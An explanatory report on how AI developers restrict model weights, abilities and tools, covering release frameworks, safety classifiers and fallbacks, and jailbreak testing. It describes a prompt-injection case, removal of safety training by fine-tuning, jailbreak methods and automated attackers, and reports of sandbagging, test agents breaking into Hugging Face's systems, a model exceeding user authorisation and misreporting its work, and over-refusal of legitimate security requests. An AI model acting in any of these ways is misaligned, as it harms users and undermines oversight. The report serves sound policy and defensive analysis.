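# Limiting access to sensitive AI capabilities, model weights and tools in untrusted settings

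## What is being limited, and from whom?

AI developers rarely release everything they build. When they offer a model to the public, they may keep its underlying files on their own computers, block requests on certain subjects, hide part of the model's output or decline to connect it to other software. Such limits matter most in untrusted deployment, where the user, the machine running the model or the data it reads may be hostile. Their drawback is that they restrict honest users as well as dishonest ones.

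### Models, weights, outputs and tools

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Nobody writes its rules by hand; during training, software feeds the program a vast number of examples and adjusts the strength of the connections between its processing units until the outputs improve. These strengths, called weights, are numbers that hold what the model has learned, and a large model has billions of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files, and anyone who copies them can run and alter the model without the developer.

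Outputs are whatever the model sends back, including text, images, computer code and sometimes details such as the probability it gave to each word. Tools are other programs that a developer connects to the model so that it can act, such as a web browser or an email account. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a long task with little supervision. Most people use models only through a system such as ChatGPT, in which the developer has combined one or more models with a chat window, filters and web access. Those filters are separate from the model's weights, so a copy of the weights does not include them.

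Developers can let people use a model in two basic ways. They can run it on their own computers and answer requests over the internet, or they can publish the weights for download, which makes it an open-weight model. A developer that runs the model itself can keep adjusting the service from its own side. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page includes notices that access to an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, was unavailable, that access was restored, and that the model's biology safeguards now block fewer harmless requests.

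Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer also cannot make anyone install a repaired version. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern for the same reason.

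Safeguards trained into a model remain when its weights are shared, but they can be removed cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. The same survey cites another team that removed protections from a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service, so keeping weights private is not a complete defence. The developer can at least close such a service once it notices the misuse.

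Openness also has benefits. Outside researchers can inspect an open-weight model, and an organisation can run it on sensitive records without sending them to anyone. Developers disagree about how to weigh these benefits against the risks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, and NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open ones. The division is not strict, since OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025.

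### Three untrusted settings

The hostile party can stand in three different places.

The untrusted party may be the user. For example, someone with an ordinary chatbot subscription might ask for a message that will trick a colleague into giving up a password. The developer controls the machine and the weights, so the danger comes entirely from the request.

The untrusted party may be the owner of the machine the model runs on. For example, if a company ships a photo app with the model stored on the phone, the phone's owner could copy the model and remove its filter. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) reports that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

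The untrusted party may also be whoever wrote something the model reads. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to summarise the week's email, and one message contains a line in white text telling the assistant to forward the traveller's passport scan. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The user is honest, the machine has not been compromised, and the attacker has no account with the developer.

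A safeguard against one of these parties often does not protect against another. Checking customers' identities will not stop an email that contains malicious instructions, and a filter on the developer's server cannot stop a thief who already has the weights. It therefore helps to list what a developer can withhold and whom each restriction guards against.

| What the developer withholds | Example | Whom it mainly guards against |
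|---|---|---|
| The whole model | A company uses a finished model only in-house | Hostile users and machine owners |
| An ability | A service declines requests to break into a network | Hostile users |
| A piece of knowledge | A developer removes sexual images from an image generator's training data | Hostile users, and machine owners who strip off filters |
| The weights | Customers send questions to a server and never receive the files | Hostile machine owners |
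| Details of the output | A service returns the answer without the probabilities behind it | Users who want to copy the model |
| A tool | An email assistant can read messages but cannot send them | Authors of hostile material |
| Design secrets | A company keeps its training methods unpublished | Anyone who would rebuild the model, insiders included |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse. A model still has an ability that has been blocked, and a clever enough request may draw it out. No request can draw out an ability the model never learned, although a determined owner of the weights may be able to teach it to the model.

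### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the best-known account of how these limits fit together. Structured access means letting people use a model through a service the developer controls, without giving them the model itself. Shevlane argues that the developer needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. They can be built into the software or the procedures around it. For example, a developer that does not want its model making medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet customers and reject those who plan to diagnose. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around these rules by retraining the model, editing its code or building their own version.

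The case for a cloud service rests on the fact that a file of weights is both information people can copy and a tool they can use. An owner can reveal some facts and withhold others, but Shevlane argues that no amount of disclosure lets the recipient of a working tool do only good things with it. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either found a substitute for the missing code online and had full use of the model, or couldn't use it at all.

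A service lets customers use a model without giving them the information needed to run it themselves. The developer can log and cap requests, cut off customers who break the rules, and change the rules later. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case. Caps on requests also make it harder to collect answers for training a copy of the model.

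Some products cannot work this way. A self-driving car cannot count on an internet connection, so its model has to be on board. Developers can protect the weights by scrambling or encrypting them, storing them in hardware that is hard to open, or using confidential computing, in which the chip keeps programs encrypted even while they run. Shevlane still calls local control "an uphill struggle". Control in the cloud is also far from reliable. Tests summarised in a key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But a cloud service gives the developer a chance to see the attempts and respond.

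An obvious objection to structured access is that it gives a great deal of power to companies with commercial interests. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, whereas publishing the weights gives each person the freedom to use the technology but gives nobody a say in how others use it. This is a fair point about what "democratising" AI means, but it depends on outside institutions setting the rules. In Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of the same argument, OpenAI still decides which applications of GPT-3 to permit.

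### From GPT-2 to the present

The first prominent attempt to hold back a language model was earlier and cruder. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights). The company published a much smaller version but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. EFF, the digital-rights group, left open whether withholding the model was right but criticised how OpenAI did it, warning that it was risky to hint at dangers without backing them up.

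OpenAI then adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions with time to study each. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Selected research partners got the larger versions early. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. On releasing the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceded that motivated actors could build such models anyway. The lack of such evidence after nine months may mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that the model was never very dangerous.

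Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access. The smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless work, and people who downloaded them could modify them freely.

With GPT-3, OpenAI began offering its models as a service. It later judged that this had let it measure and reduce harms better than a hands-off approach, but admitted it had been slow to deal with some misuse where it lacked clear policies. By 2026 developers could limit particular abilities without weakening the rest of a model. Anthropic at first confined Claude Mythos Preview to a handful of organisations, then released a public model of the same class, with safeguards, less than three months later, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's current public model, Fable 5.2, passes many biology and cybersecurity questions to less capable models, and teams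 in those fields can apply for adjusted safeguards.

### The cost to legitimate users

Access is limited in biology and cybersecurity because skills in both are dual use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of the question "what are the most effective ways to hack this network?", which a criminal might ask but the network's own security staff should ask too. Shevlane adds that people can turn a purely beneficial system into a harmful one. In 2021 two researchers did this with MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that penalised toxic molecules. According to Anderljung and Hazell, the researchers reversed the penalty by swapping a 1 and a 0, ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 laptop and got a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX.

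How much a restriction achieves depends on uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already give. Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who attempt a task with the model against people who have, for example, only the internet. The choice of comparison can determine the result. In 2019 OpenAI justified releasing the full GPT-2 partly by citing a survey in which readers scored its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version already public. The increase looks much larger when compared with the version before that, which scored 6.07. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can in this way add up to a substantial risk.

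Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. To weigh a restriction, they propose multiplying two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from use. The second is the share of the harm that the restriction removes divided by the share of the benefit that it destroys. If the product is above 1, the harm prevented is greater than the benefit lost.

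Suppose, with invented figures, that misuse of a chemistry assistant does a tenth as much harm as proper use does good, and that a filter stops 90 per cent of the harm. If the filter also destroys 5 per cent of the benefit, the harm it prevents is 1.8 times the benefit it destroys (0.1 × 90/5), and the filter is worth having. If it destroys 12 per cent, the ratio falls to 0.75 and the filter does more harm than good. The assumed ratio of harm to benefit is the least reliable figure here, since nobody has a good estimate of the damage from a catastrophe that has not happened. Anderljung and Hazell accept fairly blunt restrictions where the possible harm is severe enough.

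*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 per cent of all requests and 43.8 per cent of those about system hardening, the work of closing off routes an attacker could use. The models date from 2024, and the count includes vague answers as well as outright refusals, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Safeguards still affect legitimate work, which is why Anthropic has verification programmes for affected teams.

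One way to make restrictions less of a burden is to fit them to the task. Computer security has a long-standing rule for this, called least privilege, which is to give a person or program only the access the task requires. An assistant that only summarises email, for example, does not need to be able to send it. The rule is harder to apply to people, because the developer has to find out what their task is, and asking them is not enough. In the competition data, models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students mentioned their authorised role and 11.6 per cent of the others. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the first group to leave the role out, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. They suspect that the models had learned to treat such claims as a trick, since attackers make them too.

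## How do developers decide what to release, and in what form?

A developer choosing how to release a model has to know what the model can do, how much of that an attacker could already get elsewhere, and whether its safeguards would hold. It can then publish the weights, offer the model to everyone through its own service, reserve some abilities for vetted customers, or keep the model to itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written a policy for this decision, all based on what *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* calls capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer has to strengthen security and tighten limits on use.

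### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure in detail for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy laws in California and the European Union, has a much lower threshold and includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

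OpenAI's testers try to find out how much an attacker could get from a model, so they use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. They start with automated tests, each with a score set in advance that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order slower work such as laboratory studies. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

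Such tests can easily understate what a model can do. Scaffolds keep improving after release, and a model might perform worse in tests than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. This is cautious, but it means the classification partly reflects the testers' uncertainty.

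OpenAI judges uplift by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the first biology threshold if it helps people with basic training create a known threat meaningfully more than unlimited access to those older tools would. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline when it assesses whether a model can replace a rare weapons expert. Both baselines are fixed, which avoids the shifting comparisons that OpenAI used with GPT-2.

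If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The last step is to judge the safeguards. According to OpenAI, a developer could argue that hostile users cannot get the model to help them, that monitoring would catch them before they did too much harm, or that the people with access would not misuse the model. None of these arguments works for open weights, so the case for publishing a model's weights has to rest mostly on the model being too weak to do severe harm.

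### What happens at a threshold

OpenAI defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A High model makes existing kinds of attack significantly easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of attack, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even while developing it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and one for automated research. A fourth applies to AI systems that organisations rely on so heavily that sabotage by the AI could make a later catastrophe more likely.

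| Ability | OpenAI's response | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Safeguards against misuse before release | Filters, exemptions for trusted users, and continual attempts to break the filters |
| Helping experts create new weapons of this kind | A halt to development until OpenAI has set a standard for safeguards | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses |
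| Breaking into many well-protected systems without human guidance | The same halt | No threshold |
| Automating AI research | Tighter security at the High level, and a halt at the Critical level | Security research, full logs of AI development, and outside review |

The halts in OpenAI's column depend on a standard that its 2025 framework does not contain. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical models. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

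Anthropic has moved away from automatic pauses. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. A February 2026 rewrite separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

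That may well be right, but it makes the thresholds less binding. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Otherwise its chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risk is acceptable. If their case depends heavily on the risks that competitors' systems already pose, the board and a separate body of trustees must also approve it.

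### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it to a limited group of organisations for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic made wider release of such models conditional on safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Its current policy has no cybersecurity threshold, but allows the company to withhold a model for reasons outside the listed thresholds.

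OpenAI faced a similar decision in August with GPT-6 Astra, and this time a formal threshold applied. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

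By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5 per cent, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. Astra's perfect score shows that the test was too easy to measure the model's limits. Astra may also have seen answers in its training data, a problem known as contamination.

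OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra took control of the program far more often than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Twenty flaws in one piece of software is a narrow sample, but experts also tested Astra on other targets. It broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. These results are stronger evidence for the threshold than the perfect score because they involve previously unknown flaws in well-protected software.

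The evidence on safeguards is harder to interpret. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a nearly 60 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has separate programs that look for misuse and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. The success rate against all these layers together could be much lower. OpenAI says the safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra for such work, but it gives no figure for how robust they must be.

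OpenAI only partly followed its rule about halting development. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, while other work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. The company made these changes partly because of a separate incident in July, when AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. It also promised to revise the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI resumed its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra six days later, as its *Safety overview* (2026) announced. By then it had added many safeguards, but had judged them case by case instead of against a standard published in advance.

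In this release, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a version that reviews code for security problems but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders later. It expected the restrictions to interrupt more legitimate work at launch than it intended them to in the long run.

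OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, the day before its annual developer conference. Ray (2026) reported the company's confirmation in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* that the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised and fell short in how it reported its work to them. Vetting customers would not have solved this problem, since the model could exceed its instructions even with an honest user. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a review that each model must now pass before moving from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

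### Testing a model before publishing its weights

A developer cannot withdraw published weights, so it has to estimate beforehand what other people could turn the model into. OpenAI therefore fine-tunes a model during testing if it plans to release the weights. Under OpenAI's framework, publishing the weights of an existing model can require a new assessment, because the earlier one may have relied on safeguards that would no longer apply.

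OpenAI tested gpt-oss, which it published with open weights in August 2025, by fine-tuning it to be as dangerous as its researchers could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it with web browsing on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, practice exercises in which players break into systems to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the altered model with other open and closed models.

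The altered gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below the High level in both areas. It may have provided slightly more help in biology than other open-weight models, but it was not a large advance over them. OpenAI cited these results in deciding to publish.

This is a much better test than checking whether the finished model refuses harmful requests, but its result still depends on the testers' skill and effort. Attackers can keep working on the same weights for years as training methods and scaffolds improve. Comparing the model with other open models, unlike comparing it with o3, could also let risk build up gradually, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

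A test of this kind would almost certainly rule out publishing the weights of a model with Astra's abilities. The public version depends on refusals, monitoring and control over who gets the advanced features, and an attacker with the weights could avoid all three.

### Two schemes for sorting access

Developers' thresholds indicate when a model needs protection, but they give little guidance on which outsiders should have it. One answer, differential access, is to release cybersecurity abilities in a way that helps defenders more than attackers. It has three settings:

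- Promote access: the developer spreads lower-risk abilities widely, for example by publishing weights or offering defenders money to adopt them.
- Manage access: the developer offers riskier abilities to users whose identity it has checked, and monitors what they do.
- Deny by default: the developer reserves the most dangerous abilities for a few carefully vetted defenders. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments can use them.

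Developers should also consider how safely a defending organisation could handle a powerful tool and how much other people depend on that organisation. A hospital, for instance, might be very important but lack the staff to run such a tool, so it could benefit more if a security company used the tool on its behalf. The argument for finding ways to give such defenders access is that a general ban does not keep such tools from attackers, who can steal a model, build their own, or use an open-weight model that is only slightly less capable.

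A developer can apply these settings separately to different abilities of one model. Astra's public code review is close to "promote access", while its more advanced cyber work started near "deny by default". But the scheme has no numerical boundary between lower and higher risk, and the developer still decides whose security matters most, so a company could follow every step and still favour its largest customers.

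*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* proposes that regulators or independent bodies sort whole AI systems into tiers. Tier 1 is for learning and consists of deliberately limited models that anyone may download. Tier 2 is for research and development. Its users identify themselves, and controls tighten as the systems become more capable. Tier 3 covers systems at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations could use these, their activity would be recorded, and the weights would not be public.

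Assessors rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest of the four ratings determines the tier:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>capability</sub>, *T*<sub>autonomy</sub>, *T*<sub>consequence</sub>, *T*<sub>use and safety</sub>)

A modest tutoring program would normally belong in Tier 1, but the autonomy to work for long periods with authority to act on students' accounts would push it towards Tier 3. This rule stops a developer from getting a lower tier by describing a powerful system as educational. Assessors can also move a system up a tier if its developer has not shown that it is safe. For an open-weight model, the developer has to show that the safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning.

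The formula combines the ratings but doesn't specify how to assign them. The line between Tiers 2 and 3 depends mainly on tests of dangerous abilities, as developers' existing thresholds do, so it is subject to the same uncertainties. Taking the highest rating can also produce odd results. Even a quite weak system would fall in Tier 3 if it were offered for use in financial market operations. The scheme reserves frontier systems for vetted organisations, so applying it strictly would also have kept Astra from ordinary ChatGPT subscribers. The proposal acknowledges that restricting access concentrates power in fewer hands, and relies on a broad Tier 2 to limit this.

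### Are warnings of danger a form of publicity?

A company that calls its own model dangerous is also telling customers that the model is powerful. Mythos Preview, like GPT-2 before it, drew complaints from outsiders, in this case researchers who could not check Anthropic's claims without access to the model. This problem is partly unavoidable in cybersecurity, because publishing the details of a flaw before the software's makers have fixed it would endanger users. The best evidence is therefore often still secret when the company announces its decision.

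Outsiders can check some of that evidence later. OpenAI began reporting the two V8 flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm whether the flaws are real. A company that invented such discoveries would risk exposure within months. Claims about how well a model could help make a biological weapon are harder to verify, because publishing the test answers could help an attacker.

Restraint has also had drawbacks for OpenAI, which is evidence against the idea that the warnings are only marketing. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of an event where developers expected major announcements. This does not prove that its risk assessments are accurate, since a reputation for caution is also valuable to a company that sells AI.

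Commercial pressure can also lead a company to play down danger. It gains attention by announcing that a model has reached a dangerous level, but it earns money from the model only if it then judges the safeguards good enough to sell it. OpenAI made both judgements about Astra in the same announcement. Outside testing could help with both, and OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. However, its framework provides for outside evaluation only when the company thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if the trustees ask for one, or if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the company has cut important safety information from its public report.

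## How can one model offer different abilities to different people?

A developer can give some customers access to more abilities than others by running one model with different safeguards, without training a second model. Anthropic did this on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the security teams and infrastructure companies in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights. Fable has extra safeguards covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and Mythos users work without some of them.

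Anthropic can lift each safeguard separately. The Glasswing partners got a version of Mythos without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to vet selected biologists and then give them a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

This arrangement lets Anthropic tighten or loosen a safeguard without retraining the model. But Fable's weights still hold everything Mythos can do, and the company thinks a determined, well-funded state could have a significant chance of accessing the unprotected biology abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

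### From request to fallback

The main difference between Fable and Mythos lies in their safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch requests and answers and block those in defined categories. Suppose a Fable user asks for a program that takes over a web browser through a known flaw. Three things happen:

1. A small detector called a probe reads the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its processing units as it works. Anthropic runs the probe on all traffic.
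2. If the probe flags the conversation, a separate language model trained for this job examines it. The system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block.
3. If it blocks, a less capable model answers instead, and a notice tells the user which one. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls the switch a fallback.

The third step is different for companies that build Fable into their own software. By default, they get a code giving the category of the refusal instead of an answer. Their programmers can then send the request to another model themselves or ask Anthropic to switch models automatically.

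To train the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges and added variations that imitated jailbreaks. It then ran automated attackers against the classifiers and added their attacks to the training data. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because such tasks make large-scale abuse possible.

Long tasks are also hard to judge because each step may look harmless. When Anthropic ran the ExploitBench test, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. The classifiers therefore have to assess the whole conversation. 10a Labs, a testing company, spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past the same kind of safeguards. It found that the safeguards detected the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together.

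A fallback is safe only if the weaker model's help is tolerable. In one test, Anthropic gave models a set of crashes caused by flaws in Firefox and asked for a working attack. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 per cent of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 per cent. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws from a description, where Mythos scored 83.8 per cent and Opus 78.1 per cent. Falling back thus removes most of the ability to write attacks but little of the ability to reproduce known flaws. CyberScoop noted that Fable users would still have impressive cybersecurity abilities, though not unique ones. Anthropic argues that the fallback provides no uplift, because a blocked user gets nothing that Opus customers did not already have.

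### Where the line runs in cybersecurity

Anthropic later published the categories that Fable 5's classifiers should distinguish.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing an exploit while testing a client's defences with permission | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
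| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible computer systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow |

The categories reflect how much an activity helps attackers compared with defenders. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software. Whether work in the high-risk category is honest or criminal depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and a classifier cannot verify either from the conversation. Security professionals who need these abilities must therefore use a version like Mythos.

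Anthropic used uplift to decide which searches for software flaws Fable should help with. Fable was supposed to help find flaws that other widely available models could find, and to block searches for flaws that only it could find. This rule is hard to apply because the classifier has to estimate how difficult a flaw is to find before anyone has found it, and the right answer changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. With Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic let all users search source code for flaws but still blocked them from using it to write exploits.

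### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes, especially with ambiguous requests, so Anthropic has them block some requests that are probably harmless to stop more of the harmful ones. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. A wider margin catches more attackers who disguise their requests well, but it also blocks more harmless requests, which are called false positives.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made Fable's margin much larger than in any previous launch. Fable was better at cyberattacks than earlier public models, so attackers had more reason to try to bypass its safeguards and could do more damage if they succeeded. Anthropic also wanted to release the model before it had finished making the classifiers more precise. Dianne Penn, one of its product heads, told Axios that the company expected fewer harmless requests to fall back as testing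 continued.

In biology the margin covered almost the whole subject. Much of the field is dual use. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic decided to block nearly all biology requests at first, and estimated that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. This was clearly a good trade for someone who never asks about biology. A biologist was no worse off than with Opus 4.8, but paid Fable's higher price for the rest of the work.

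The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. If a trick makes the classifier only slightly more permissive, the extra requests it lets through fall in the margin and were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic judged that a bypass Amazon researchers reported in June was of this kind, but still trained a new classifier to stop it. The new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

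### Why most blocked requests are harmless

If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. In an invented example, users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier blocks 95 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, which comes to 95 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
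|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

The classifier blocks 95 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 1,050 is harmful. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the classifier would have to block about one harmless request in 100,000 instead of one in 100. A single block is therefore very weak evidence that a user means harm, and a developer that closed accounts after one block would mostly punish honest customers.

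The same arithmetic shows the effect of widening a safety margin. Suppose a wider margin raises the share of harmful requests blocked to 99 per cent and the share of harmless requests blocked to 3 per cent. It would stop four more harmful requests and about 200,000 more harmless ones, or 50,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. That would be far too many if the harmful requests were for spam, but perhaps reasonable if one of them could help start an epidemic.

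Developers can reduce the effect of false alarms on honest users in two ways. A fallback gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of none, and a second check can clear many of the false alarms. If a second classifier correctly cleared nine in ten of the 100,000 false alarms in the example, about 10,000 harmless requests would remain blocked. The second classifier would also have to keep blocking harmful requests, which is difficult when attackers are trying to fool both classifiers.

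The example overstates the classifier's protection in one respect, because it treats each of the five misses as bad luck. An attacker who discovers a working jailbreak can reuse it, and the catch rate for that attacker could fall from 95 per cent to almost nothing. Developers therefore cannot judge how safe a system is from its average catch rate on ordinary harmful requests alone. They also need to test it by having people attack it.

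### How well the safeguards held

The most serious failure would be a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks most or all of the harmful tasks in a field. Anthropic said at launch that outsiders had found none in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses.

This is weaker evidence about Fable than it sounds. Contestants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards added, and Anthropic estimated the hours from about 100,000 attempts. The contestants found two jailbreaks, each of which worked for only one of the simpler tasks. In a smaller private contest, people made 2,000 attempts on Fable itself and none succeeded. Neither group could automate its attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or go back to an earlier point in the conversation after being blocked.

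Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards with an automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 trained to help with anything. It could spend 400 turns on a task, split it into innocent-looking pieces and rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker got Fable to complete 5 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent for Opus 4.7, each with its normal safeguards. This is evidence that Fable's safeguards were an improvement, because all three models faced the same attacker. However, many of the tasks were simple, and a skilled person might have done better than the automated attacker.

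The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got further than the bounty hunters. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that made Fable answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack with tools. They could not reliably get it to complete a long attack, but were still working on this when Fable went on sale. The institute cautioned that the time it took does not measure the strength of the safeguards, partly because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

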